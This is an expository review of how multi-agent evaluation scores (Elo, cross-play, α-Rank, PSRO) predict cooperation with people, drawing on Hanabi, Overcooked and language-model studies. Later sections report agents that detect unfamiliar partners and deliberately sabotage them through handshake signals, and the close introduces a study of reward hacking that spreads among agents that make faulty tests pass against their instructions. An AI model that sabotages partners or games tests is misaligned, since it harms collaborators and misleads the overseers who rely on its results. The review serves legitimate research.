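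The researchers measured seven features of how the models played to find out what success depended on. The best predictors were influence, or how much a model's messages changed what others thought and did, and predictability, or how accurately the others foresaw its moves. Learning from earlier rounds also helped, while planning ahead and predicting other players' moves mattered least. Models that were easily influenced tended to do worse. Together, the features were considerably better than Elo ratings at predicting which of two models would earn more.

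One encouraging result is that models whose moves others could foresee tended to earn more, since people usually want to know what a partner will do next. But a predictable agent isn't necessarily honest or well-meaning, as Always Defect is perfectly predictable. Influence could come from good arguments or from manipulation. And a person might well want a partner who can be persuaded, though being persuadable counted against a model here.

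None of the seven features counts lies or broken promises, so the results don't show whether the top models reached their rank by deceiving others. The closest feature is "assertiveness", which measures how much a model's choices harm the other players. It mattered in every game, but it helped models in some and hurt them in others. GPT-5 got its highest rating, 1686, in the game with the shared resource. A model can outscore the others there by persuading everyone to preserve the resource or by taking more than its share while the others hold back, and Elo rewards both equally.

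The influence scores are also fairly rough. Another language model assigned them, from 0 to 3, after reading the conversations and the players' private reasoning, and the same model judged planning and learning. A second judge gave the same score in 54% of cases and came within one point in 81%. Shoresh and colleagues plan to check these scores against human judgements and to include people in later games.

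Shoresh and colleagues compared what two models earned in parallel games, where one model replaces the other and the remaining players stay the same. Comparing what the remaining players earned would show which model left them better off, which is closer to what a partner would want to know. This would need no new matches.

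## Coordination games: do agents that work well with other AIs work well with people?

In a common-payoff game, an agent can't profit at its partner's expense, but two capable players can still fail because they coordinate in different ways. An agent's score with other AI agents is therefore useful to a person only if those agents coordinate roughly as people do.

### Cross-play tables and private conventions

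Researchers make a cross-play table in the same way as any other score table, and in a common-payoff game each entry is the pair's average shared score. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, take three averages from such a table:

- self-play
- cross-play within a method, with an agent from a separate training run of the same method
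- cross-play between methods, with agents that other methods produced

Their pool of about 20 agents played Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players give a limited number of hints about colours and numbers, and try to build five piles in numerical order, scoring up to 25 points. One of the best agents averaged 24.2 points in self-play and 23.9 with other runs of the same method, but only 13.5 with agents from other methods.

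The drop can be much larger. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which introduced the game as a test for AI, reports that learning agents from separate training runs scored barely above zero together. Hand-written programs that follow similar rules lose much less. *The Convention Gap* (2026) reports results for seven such programs, with 100 games for each of the 49 ordered pairings. The best program scored 17.6 with a copy of itself and 17.3 with its best partner among the other six.

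Agents trained by self-play do badly with unfamiliar partners because the training rewards any convention that both copies of the agent share, however arbitrary. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) mentions Hanabi agents that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no person would immediately understand.

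Carroll and colleagues also explain why self-play worked so well in contests such as Go. In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent's mistake can only help an agent that has prepared for a perfect opponent. In one of their examples, an agent chooses a move that guarantees it at least 3 points and gets 7 when the opponent errs. In the cooperative version, the agent chooses a move that would earn both players 8 points, but they get 1 when the partner makes an unexpected move.

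Cross-play removes the reward for private codes, but, as the convention pool showed, it can't reveal which convention people use.

### Overcooked: three ways to train a cook

Carroll and colleagues tested this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two players share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it on a plate. Each soup earns both players 20 points. The researchers designed five kitchens, some so narrow that the players get in each other's way.

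They recorded about 16 games between people for each kitchen, split the recordings in half, and trained one model on each half to imitate the players, a technique called behaviour cloning. The first model served as a training partner, and the second stood in for a person during testing. They then compared agents trained in self-play, together in a population, or with the first human model.

The self-play and population agents did extremely well with agents of the same kind and much worse with the proxy, often no better than a model that imitated people. Some of the drop was unavoidable because the proxy was a weaker cook, but that doesn't explain all of it, since an agent trained directly with the proxy scored far higher with it.

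Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each person with only one of the three kinds of agent. The agent trained with a human model scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. The differences were smaller than with the proxy, probably because people learned to work around the agents' habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, self-play agents kept walking in one direction and colliding with people until the people gave way.

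Another possible explanation is that the human model helped only because it behaved less predictably and so exposed the agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but could not rule it out.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) strengthened this explanation in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random starting point, and saved each one before training, halfway to its final score and at the end. This gave them 96 partners with different habits and levels of skill. They then trained a new agent with all of these partners, which stayed fixed, so the new agent had to adapt to them. The method is called Fictitious Co-Play (FCP).

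The saved earlier versions were essential. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game with partners the agent had not trained with.

| FCP agent trained with ↓, tested with → | Human proxy | Other self-play agents | Untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners at all three stages | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Fully trained partners only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |

With all three groups of test partners, FCP also scored higher than self-play, population training and training with a human model. Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play with agents from each method and state a preference after every two games. FCP again scored significantly higher than the three alternatives, and people strongly preferred it. In this case, the agent that did best with unfamiliar AI partners also did best with people and was the one they liked most. But these tests compared only four methods,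 and the AI partners were deliberately varied, unlike those in most pools.

### Capture the flag

Agents trained without human data had already become good partners in a team game. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play capture the flag in the video game Quake III Arena from screen pixels and game points. They trained a population of agents together and used Elo ratings to match players of similar strength. Each agent developed its own internal rewards for events on the way to a win.

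In a tournament with people, the agents won more often than strong human players, both as teammates and as opponents. Participants also rated the agents as more collaborative than human players.

The training method alone can't explain this success, because population training did poorly in Overcooked. Strouse and colleagues note the same contrast and suggest that when all agents share one score, training them together encourages them to play alike, so they get little experience of other styles.

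The games also differ. Carroll and colleagues argue that in team contests, an AI teammate may help mainly through its own ability. A person with a very fast and accurate teammate will win more often even if the two barely coordinate.

A simple model shows when this is enough. Suppose that a pair's score is the sum of the two players' skills, plus a bonus c if they follow the same convention:

U(i,j) = skill(i) + skill(j) + c × (1 if the conventions match, otherwise 0).

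The scores in the convention pool fit this exactly if A has a skill of 1.25, B has a skill of 0.75 and the bonus is 7.5. The bonus is 15 times the difference in skill, so which agent is better depends on the partner's convention. The human proxy's scores also fit if it has a skill of 0.25 and follows B's convention 80% of the time. If the bonus were less than 0.5, A would be the better partner for everyone, and any pool would rank the two correctly.

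Capture the flag is probably closer to that second case. Both teammates want to take the other team's flag and protect their own, and each can help without a prearranged code. The agents also learned to follow and defend, which people readily understand. This may help explain the collaboration ratings, which skill alone might not have produced.

### What Hanabi players thought of their partners

Hanabi is closer to the other extreme, because almost every hint depends on how the partner interprets it. In 2021, Siu and several of the same colleagues compared two AI partners for human players. SmartBot follows hand-written rules based on common human conventions. Other-Play is a learning agent designed to avoid arbitrary codes, and it scores well with other AI agents. People rated Other-Play poorly, and higher scores in the experiment did not lead to higher ratings. *Reinforcement Learning on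 Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) also reports that people considered rule-based agents better teammates, although learning agents had begun to slightly outperform them.

In 2025, Siu and colleagues published a larger study with eight agents and 241 people. The table shows the agents' average scores with other AI agents. Aux marks a version of an agent that was also trained to predict whether its cards are playable. Off-Belief Learning trains an agent in levels. The first level relies only on what the cards and hints reveal, and each later level assumes a partner from the level before.

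| Agent | Self-play | Same method | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play (Aux) | 23.9 | 23.0 | 16.4 |
| Any-Play (Aux) | 23.1 | 22.0 | 16.1 |
| Off-Belief, level 2 | 23.4 | 23.3 | 14.8 |
| Off-Belief, level 4 | 24.2 | 23.9 | 13.5 |
| Off-Belief, level 1 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 12.5 |
| SmartBot | 23.3 | – | 10.4 |
| HolmesBot (rule-based) | 20.7 | – | 6.2 |
| RandomBot | 1.2 | – | 1.6 |

Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, and the first game with each was practice. They earned a dollar for each point of their average score. After each set of games, they answered questions about teamwork, trust and predictability, and the researchers combined the answers into a teamwork rating.

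Other-Play and Any-Play, the two agents that scored best when paired with agents built with other methods, got low teamwork ratings from people. They also scored lower with people than the Off-Belief agents did, so the problem wasn't just that people disliked their style. The Off-Belief agents got some of the highest ratings, so people don't dislike learning agents in general. People rated Other-Play and SmartBot about equally this time.

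The next table shows how closely several measures tracked the teamwork ratings, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Measure | Correlation, all agents | Without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the person | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Self-play | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Cross-play within a method | – | 0.23 |
| Cross-play between methods | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Variety of moves | −0.09 | 0.30 |
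| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |

Cross-play between methods appears useful only because RandomBot is an obviously bad partner. Among the other seven agents, cross-play scores have almost no correlation with the ratings.

Siu and colleagues conclude that an agent's average score with other AI agents predicts people's ratings better than its score with people does. The table only weakly supports this. Self-play scores predict ratings better than human scores only when RandomBot is included. Cross-play within a method has a slightly higher correlation with ratings than the human score does, but it covers only the five learning agents, so the two correlations are based on different sets of agents. The human score is also an average of only three games, and the resulting noise would weaken its correlation with ratings.

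The significance tests are a bigger problem. The 241 people gave two ratings each, but each AI-only measure has only one value per agent. Hundreds of ratings can show that people like one agent more than another without showing which of the agents' many differences is responsible. With seven agents, several unrelated properties could easily correlate with the ratings by chance.

People in the study could also press a button when a move seemed questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the agent had enough information to know that the card couldn't be played. Such mistakes may reduce people's trust in an agent even if they barely affect its average score. But they don't fully explain the low ratings of Other-Play and Any-Play, because in AI-only games those agents made this mistake in about 1.2% of moves, compared with 0.8–1.0% for the Off-Belief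 agents.

Siu and colleagues point out that cross-play between methods depends heavily on which agents are in the pool, and that a different selection could have produced a stronger or weaker correlation.

### Ranking agents by who wants them as a partner

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Open-ended Learning Framework for Zero-shot Coordination*, propose a measure designed for cooperation. (Zero-shot coordination means working with an unfamiliar partner without practice.) It turns the score table into a graph of preferences:

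1. Draw an arrow from each agent to the partner with which it scores highest, not counting its own copy.
2. Count the arrows that arrive at each agent and scale the counts to run from 0 to 1.
3. Subtract the result from 1. This gives the agent's preference centrality, where 0 is best and 1 means that no agent prefers it.

Suppose the human proxy joins the convention pool. In the skill model, two proxies score 5.6 together.

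| Shared score | A | B | Human proxy | Best partner | Average with others | Preference centrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 3 | Proxy | 2.5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 7 | Proxy | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Human proxy | 3 | 7 | 5.6 | B | 5 | 0 |

α-Rank with separate seats would favour A, because two copies of A make the best team. Preference centrality ignores self-play and ranks A last.

Unlike an average, this measure counts only the partner each agent scores highest with. Li and colleagues used it to examine an existing method for training Overcooked agents. The average score kept rising during training, even though more and more agents in the population got their best results with earlier versions instead of the newest ones.

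Counting only first choices, however, can give the worst score to the agent that would be the safest partner for a stranger. Suppose a generalist scores 8 with everyone, while two pairs of specialists score 9 within their pair and 1 with members of the other pair. The generalist averages 8 and each specialist 4.75, but the generalist gets the worst possible preference centrality because every specialist's first choice is its own partner.

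Li and colleagues use a more detailed measure to choose training partners. They calculate how unpopular each agent is with a version of PageRank, the web-page ranking method. A group's value is the average score of its pairs, with more weight on unpopular agents. An agent's Shapley value is how much it adds to a group's value, averaged over every order in which the agents could join. Agents with low Shapley values appear more often as training partners, so the new agent practises with those that are hard to work with.

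The resulting agents scored higher than four alternatives in all five Overcooked kitchens when paired with a human proxy. The recommended version also scored highest in four of the five kitchens with a group of other trained agents as partners.

### Choosing varied test partners

Later tests with people, reported in *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), were less favourable to this method. *ZSC-Eval* is a toolkit in which all candidates play with the same test partners, as in Melting Pot, rather than with one another. It is designed to make those partners as varied as possible.

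Wang and colleagues first create partners with particular habits. They train one agent on the normal game reward plus rewards or penalties for events such as picking up a plate or standing still. Its teammate trains on the normal reward alone, and so learns to work well with a partner with those habits. In Overcooked, this produced up to 194 partners, each with a teammate suited to it.

The toolkit then selects up to 30 partners that require different responses. It describes each suitable teammate by a list θ of how often each event occurs in its games, and calculates

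K(i,j) = θ(i) · θ(j)

for every pair. The determinant of K measures the volume that the lists span. It is 0 if two lists are identical and grows as they become more different, so the toolkit searches for the set of partners with the largest determinant. An exact copy of a partner would add nothing and would not be selected. Half-trained versions of the selected partners join the test to vary the level of skill.

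Finally, the toolkit divides a candidate's score with each partner by the score of the teammate suited to that partner. This can change the ranking, as in this example with two partners:

| Candidate | With a strong partner (suited teammate scores 200) | With a weak partner (suited teammate scores 20) | Average score | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 160 | 4 | 82 | 0.50 |
| Y | 130 | 18 | 74 | 0.78 |

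X has the higher average because the weak partner hardly affects the average, but Y gets closer to the best possible score with each partner. With a full set of partners, Wang and colleagues average only the middle half of the results. This is almost the opposite of Nash averaging, which can put all the weight on the hardest partner. An agent could therefore fail completely with a fifth of its partners with little effect on its score.

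To see whether the toolkit's rankings match results with people, Wang and colleagues collected data from 145 people, who each played with seven agents in two kitchens. They compared how five of the agents ranked under different tests. The table shows each test's rank correlation with the ranking under human partners. The last column gives the correlation recalculated from their published ranks without the self-play agent, which came last in every test.

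| Kitchen | Test partners | All five agents | Without the self-play agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| | Human proxy | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| | Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Counter Circuit | ZSC-Eval | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Human proxy | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| | Self-play agents | 0.10 | −0.80 |

Any of these tests can detect that an agent trained only with itself is a poor partner. Telling the better agents apart is harder. In Counter Circuit, tests with self-play agents ranked the other four in nearly the reverse of their order with human partners. Tests with varied partners matched the human order best, but the comparison covers only four agents. Four agents can be ranked in 24 ways, so a random ranking has a 4% chance of matching perfectly and a 17% chance of matching with at most one pair of neighbours swapped.

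The method from Li and colleagues ranked second in one kitchen and first in the other when its partners were self-play agents, but fourth out of five in both when its partners were people. Results with AI partners can therefore be a poor guide to how well an agent works with people. Wang and colleagues had replaced the method's Shapley value with a simpler ranking by reward, so these results may not apply to the original version.

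ZSC-Eval could also be biased toward one of the five methods, which trains its agents with partners created in much the same way as the test partners. The toolkit ranked that method second in Coordination Ring, compared with third in the results with people.

People's rankings of the agents in this study broadly agreed with the scores, unlike in Hanabi. In Overcooked, a cook who blocks the way both annoys people and lowers the score, so how much people like an agent may be harder to separate from how well it scores.

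### Human proxies

If testing every agent with people is too slow and expensive, a good model of human play might serve instead. Early models were crude: Carroll and colleagues' models sometimes got stuck repeating the same move, and the researchers had to add a rule that made them move at random when this happened.

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built much better models of human players for Hanabi. They started with 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from an online site whose players share a set of conventions. Models trained only to imitate these players were brittle. In the three-player version, they made three mistakes and so scored zero in about 71% of games. Further training through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the imitated behaviour, reduced the share of zero scores to 0.3%.

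The extra training made the proxies slightly less accurate at imitating people. In the two-player game, they predicted a person's exact next move 63% of the time, 3 and 8 percentage points less often than the two original models did. But they gave hints about as often as people did, and had about as much information about the cards they played.

The researchers keep the proxies on their own server. Entrants must register an evaluation in advance and get 1,000 games, which makes it difficult to tune an agent to the test. They also get 3,079 human games to train on. These are the first two-player results, with a column for how badly each agent predicted human moves (lower is better):

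| Agent | Mean score | Median score | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | 21.04 | 22 | 1.33 |
| Trained with a human model | 19.41 | 20 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 | 3.52 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 | 7.81 |
| Imitation plus self-play | 12.76 | 15 | 0.96 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 12.60 |
| Imitation only | 2.12 | 0 | 0.86 |

Two proxies score an average of 22.76 when paired with each other. Off-Belief Learning scored close to that with the proxies without using any human data, and its agents were also among the partners that people rated highest in the study by Siu and colleagues. Other-Play did far worse with both the proxies and people, even though it had led that study's cross-play table. Results with the proxies therefore matched results with people where cross-play scores did not, but this evidence covers only two methods, and the versions of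 Other-Play differed slightly.

Fictitious Co-Play, the clear winner in Overcooked, was well behind in Hanabi. Dizdarević and colleagues take this as a sign that training with a varied population may not be enough in games this complex, where players also have hidden information.

Being similar to people also did not make an agent a good partner for them. The agent that only imitated people was the best at predicting their moves but the worst partner. Across the seven agents, the rank correlation between prediction accuracy and mean score is −0.21.

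The challenge also tested the language model DeepSeek-R1, but in only 100 games per setting. It averaged 5.43 points in the two-player game. When the prompt briefly explained the players' conventions for communicating, the average rose to 9.91, although the median was still zero.

Dizdarević and colleagues describe testing the proxies alongside live players as the ultimate validation, but they have not yet done this. The proxies also represent experienced players with shared conventions, whereas many of Siu and colleagues' participants were new to Hanabi.

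Whether an agent or a human expert is the better partner can depend on how experienced the other player is. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two agents built from human data scored higher than human experts when each played with a range of unfamiliar people. The agents tended to do better with less experienced players, while the experts had a clear lead with other experts. A score table with a single "human" column would not show these differences, which are uncertain because there were few games in each group.

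### Many people, few agents

These studies have involved up to 241 people but no more than eight AI partners, so there are few agents for testing whether a ranking from games between AIs also holds when the agents play with people.

In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), 66 people played with three AI partners and then chose a favourite.

| Agent | Average score with people | First choice of |
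|---|---|---|
| PIP | 476.0 | 48 people |
| GOAT | 370.4 | 8 people |
| GAMMA | 355.7 | 10 people |

PIP clearly ranks first on both measures. The other two agents switch order, but the gaps between them are too small to mean much. Even if an AI-only test had put the three agents in the same order as the scores, that would happen by chance one time in six.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) uses a design that suits the question better. It compares six training methods in Overcooked through cross-play, play with human proxies, and play with 73 people, each of whom played with all six. Six methods can be ranked in 720 ways, so a close match between the tests' rankings would be unlikely to occur by chance.

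*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) describes cross-play with artificial partners as the field's standard substitute for teamwork with people, and notes that researchers rarely test directly how well cross-play rankings predict results with people. In a planned study, 100 people will play alone and with four kinds of agent, partly to test whether the paper's own cross-play ranking holds with human partners.

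## What happens when agents are selected or trained on these scores

Developers also use scores to decide which agents to keep, copy or train further. Each decision changes the pool of agents used to compute the next round of scores.

### Selection in the PD pool

Suppose a developer repeatedly replaces the lowest-ranked of the three agents with a copy of the highest-ranked one. In the original pool, the average score in a match is 22.56 points.

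With Elo on margins, Always Defect ranks first and the other two tie for last. The developer replaces one of them with a copy of Always Defect, and the other then loses to both defectors and is replaced next. The pool ends up as three copies of Always Defect, and the average score falls to 10. Nash averaging on margins and α-Rank with one population lead to the same result, because both put Always Defect alone in first place.

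Ranking by average payoff, with self-play included, starts with the same replacement but ends differently:

| Agents in the pool | Always Defect's average | Tit for Tat's average | Average score in a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate, Always Defect, Tit for Tat | 24.67 | 23 | 22.56 |
| Two Always Defect, one Tit for Tat | 11.33 | 16 | 12.89 |
| One Always Defect, two Tit for Tat | 12.67 | 23 | 19.56 |
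| Three Tit for Tat | – | 30 | 30 |

The first step removes Always Cooperate, which Always Defect was exploiting. The defectors then score few points against any opponent, and Tit for Tat takes the lead because it scores 30 points with its own copy.

In this pool, the good outcome depends on self-play. Without it, Always Defect would still lead by 12 points to 9 after the first replacement and would take over, partly because the pool is so small. If the developer starts with three copies of each agent, selection on average payoff ends in full cooperation with or without self-play, but selection on margin-based Elo still ends in full defection.

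The model also has no new agents, whereas training keeps producing them. Suppose Late Defector, the version of Tit for Tat that defects in the last round, replaces one of the three Tit for Tat players. It averages 30.67 points and they average 29, so it takes over and the average score falls to 28. An agent that starts defecting one round earlier can then take over in the same way. After ten such newcomers, every agent defects from the first round and earns 10 points. Each newcomer had the highest average payoff when it arrived, but each takeover cost the pool 2 points per match. (This particular route depends on the agents knowing when the match will end.)

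In the convention pool, selection can make agents worse for people even though no agent exploits another. A scores 6 points to B's 5.5, so the developer replaces B with a copy of A. The average score among the AI agents rises from 5.75 to 10, but the human proxy's average score with them falls from 5 to 3.

These examples show only what can happen. Their agents never learn during a match, the scores have no noise, and the developer uses a single crude rule. Real training differs in all these ways and in what it rewards.

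### Training with Elo in a population

Population-based training is the closest real counterpart to these examples. Jaderberg and colleagues used it to train 30 agents to play capture the flag. They matched players by Elo, which kept the outcome of each game uncertain enough to learn from. While the agents learned from their internal rewards, a slower process replaced weak agents with altered copies of better ones and adjusted those rewards to make each agent's team win more often.

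This process rewards an agent for helping a team drawn from the population beat another such team, rather than for earning more than its teammates. That may be one reason the agents also worked well with people.

Balduzzi and colleagues warn that copies can cause problems when Elo guides this kind of training. Each replacement adds a near-copy to the population, so copying other agents can change an agent's rating even if its own play stays the same. Marris and colleagues argue that a rating should be "directional", meaning that trying to raise it really improves agents, and that clone invariance helps with this. But a clone-invariant rating can still reward the wrong behaviour, as Nash averaging on margins does in the PD pool.

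### Training against a mix of earlier agents

Nash equilibria and α-Rank enter training through a method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). As Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning*, describe it, PSRO starts with randomly generated agents and repeats three steps:

1. Play any missing matches to complete the score table.
2. Turn the table into a mix of agents, for example with a Nash equilibrium or α-Rank.
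3. Train a new agent to do well against that mix, and add it to the pool.

In two-player zero-sum games, PSRO eventually finds a Nash equilibrium if each new agent is a best response to the Nash mix, meaning the agent with the highest average payoff against it. To extend PSRO to other games, Muller and colleagues replaced the Nash mix with α-Rank.

Training with ordinary best responses can miss the strategy that α-Rank ranks highest. In one example, strategy X narrowly beats each of four others, which beat one another by large amounts. α-Rank gives X the whole score. But if training starts with one of the other four, the best response is always one of those four, because beating the right opponent heavily gives a higher payoff than beating everyone narrowly, so training stops without finding X.

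They therefore changed what the new agent is trained to do. In the version with one population, it maximises the share of the mix that it out-earns. If π(i) is agent i's weight in the mix, the new agent k maximises

Σ π(i) × (1 if M(k,i) > M(i,k), otherwise 0), summed over all i.

X then gets the best possible score of 1. When each seat has its own population, the new agent instead gets credit whenever it earns more than the agent it would replace earns with the same partners.

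The choice of training goal matters a lot outside zero-sum games. Suppose the pool contains only Tit for Tat, and the new agent must be one of the three strategies in the PD pool. The table shows how each strategy scores under the three training goals.

| The new agent is rewarded for | Always Cooperate | Always Defect | Tit for Tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own payoff | 30 | 14 | 30 |
| Earning more than its opponent | 0 | 1 | 0 |
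| Earning more than the agent it would replace | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the second goal adds Always Defect, which beats Tit for Tat 14–9. With a large α, α-Rank then gives Always Defect the whole score. No agent can earn more than Always Defect when playing against it, so training ends there. Muller and colleagues designed this goal to match one-population α-Rank, and it has the same bias towards agents that finish ahead of their opponents.

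In the convention pool, if PSRO starts with B in both seats, the best response is B again, because A would score 2 instead of 9. PSRO also stays with A if it starts there. α-Rank can rank the better team higher only if both conventions are already in the pool, so the convention the agents learn may depend on the random agents at the start.

Muller and colleagues tested their method on poker and, in a preliminary experiment, simulated soccer. In some poker games with three to five players, it approached a stable solution faster than approximate Nash methods did. These results are encouraging for competitive games but don't show whether the agents would make good partners.

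### Elo in the training of language models

Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *Elo-Evolve*, use Elo to choose opponents for a language model during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on general instructions and writing tasks. For each prompt, the method picks one of three other models and compares the two answers. The chance of picking opponent k is proportional to

exp(−|R − R(k)|/T),

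where R is the rating of the model in training and R(k) is the opponent's. A small T concentrates training on opponents with similar ratings, and a large T picks almost at random.

Another language model judges which of two models' answers is better, and the model in training gets a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The two competing models never work together or bargain. Basing the reward on the judge's preference avoids rewarding a model for taking from its partner, but makes the reward depend entirely on the judge.

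The judge was not very reliable. When Zhao and colleagues tested it on pairs of creative writing samples graded by human experts, it agreed with the experts on only 55–64% of pairs, depending on how far apart the grades were. Guessing would give 50%. Scoring each answer separately worked even worse, which is why they argue for comparisons. They also give no reward to any answer more than 300 words longer than the opponent's, so the model can't exploit a judge that might favour long answers.

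The training did improve the model on AlpacaEval, an automated benchmark that also compares answers. Its win rate rose from 33% to 51% after 500 steps. But the highest Elo rating did not mean the best model:

| T | Final Elo rating | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2400 | AlpacaEval win rate later fell from 50.8% to 43.6% |
| 200 | 2300 | Strong results throughout training |
| 2000 | 2000 | Consistently weaker results |

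With T = 20, the model ended up training against a single opponent. Zhao and colleagues attribute the fall to a decline in that opponent, but it could not have changed during training because they had generated all the opponents' answers in advance. More likely, the model became too specialised in beating that one opponent under that one judge. Anyone who used only the Elo rating to choose a setting would have chosen the wrong one.

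### Agents that play badly on purpose

Cooperative training has produced a stranger failure. To find varied training partners, several researchers used cross-play scores, rewarding new agents for scoring well with their own copies and badly with existing agents. The reasoning was that two agents that each do well in self-play but badly together probably follow different conventions.

*Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) shows that training on scores can produce agents that cooperate well with their own copies but not with certain other agents. In about three quarters of training games, each new agent played with a copy of itself. In the rest, it played with an existing agent and the rewards were reversed, so it gained from a low score. The new agents averaged almost 24 of the 25 possible points with their own copies and practically 0 with the existing agents.

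Most of that gap arose because the agents had learned to recognise when they were not playing with a copy of themselves and then lost on purpose, not because they had found a new convention. Losing in Hanabi takes only three wrong cards. Cui and colleagues counted how often an agent played a card that the hints had already shown to be unplayable. The new agents did this between 1.1 and 2.4 times per game with the partners they had trained against, and 1.6 times with other partners. Agents trained with Off-Belief Learning do it about 0.06 times per game in self-play.

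People would probably have done no better. An existing agent that had learned from human games scored less than 2 points with each of four agents trained this way, including three that had never trained against it.

A cross-play table can't show whether one agent is deliberately blocking another. The 2 points that A and B score together in the convention pool could come from blocking or from two cooks who keep bumping into each other by accident. Someone has to look at how the agents play to tell the difference.

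Cui and colleagues' solution, ADVERSITY, prevents the agent from working out who its partner is. At every move, the training algorithm randomly picks a hypothetical partner, either a copy of the agent or the existing agent, and reinterprets the whole game so far as if that partner had played it. The agent therefore can't tell from the history whether a high or a low score will be rewarded. ADVERSITY builds on Off-Belief Learning, which also trains on imagined versions of the game to prevent arbitrary codes.

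The table compares average scores before and after the fix. Each row is for agents trained to differ from a particular existing agent. "Separate runs" means the partner came from another training run with the same method and goal.

| Trained to differ from an agent that | With that agent, before | With that agent, after | Separate runs, before | Separate runs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers hints about numbers | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 24.1 |
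| Prefers hints about colours | 0.0 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 10.9 |
| Imitates people | 0.0 | 7.5 | 6.2 | 21.4 |
| Uses Off-Belief Learning | 0.0 | 9.1 | 3.4 | 8.3 |

Self-play scores stayed at about 24. Deliberately bad moves fell to between 0.05 and 0.10 per game, close to the normal rate of mistakes and risky bets. The agents still did badly with the partners they were trained to differ from, but now mostly because their conventions conflicted. For example, agents trained to differ from the one that preferred number hints learned to mark playable cards with colour hints.

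### Handshakes, and a test with people

ADVERSITY relies on players having hidden information, so it doesn't work in games such as Overcooked, where both players see everything. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, found the same kind of sabotage there and called the signals that trigger it handshakes. For example, one cook might put a plate in an odd place at the start. If its partner is a copy of the same agent, the partner picks up the plate and the two cooperate. If the plate stays where it is, the first cook treats its partner as a stranger and sabotages the game. Southampton's team designed its code words by hand, whereas these agents developed theirs because training rewarded them for treating strangers differently.

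Sarkar and colleagues added mixed-play. For a random part of the game, the moves come from a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar partners. The game then switches without warning to self-play, where the agent needs a high score. An agent that sabotages an unfamiliar partner therefore risks lowering its own score after the switch.

The test was a simple game in which two players on a short line try to land on the same spot. Without mixed-play, the new agent deliberately stepped off the line in 16% of games with an unfamiliar partner. With mixed-play, it never did. But when mixed-play counted too heavily, the new agent copied the existing convention in 24% of games.

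Sarkar and colleagues then used each set of partners to train an Overcooked agent and tested the results with 25 people:

| Agent's training | Average score with people |
|---|---|
| Varied partners, with mixed-play | 3.68 |
| Varied partners, without mixed-play | 2.48 |
| Partners that differ in their individual moves | 2.24 |
| Self-play | 2.08 |

The same people averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner. Mixed-play accounts for the difference between the first two rows, so removing sabotage from the training partners made the final agent much better with people. They also liked this agent most. Twenty of the 25 people mostly followed the convention that ordinary self-play had found, but nobody followed a single convention all the time, so training with varied partners still helped.

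Sarkar and colleagues' fix does not work everywhere. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, ran it in a small Overcooked kitchen. The agents scored 220 in self-play but 2 when paired with each other, because they then stood in front of the plates to stop their partner from finishing any soup.

Lauffer and colleagues instead require every agent to be a best response to at least one possible partner. An agent may then be incompatible with some partners, but it can't follow a strategy that would be bad with all of them. To enforce this, each agent trains only to score well with a partner called a manipulator, which steers what the agent learns towards low scores with the other agents. The researchers discard the manipulator after training. In the same kitchen, the resulting agents scored 240 both in self-play and with each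 other. The kitchen therefore allows little variety in conventions, although the earlier method's low cross-play score had suggested otherwise.

The same requirement helps find real weaknesses. Lauffer and colleagues trained a partner to get low scores with a fixed self-play agent that normally scored 240. The partner lowered the score to 4.6 without sabotage. It moved around the kitchen counterclockwise, as a person easily could, while the fixed agent relied on everyone going clockwise.

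### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents on programming problems. Each problem had a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents to report any task they could not complete and not to write code just to get around a test. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

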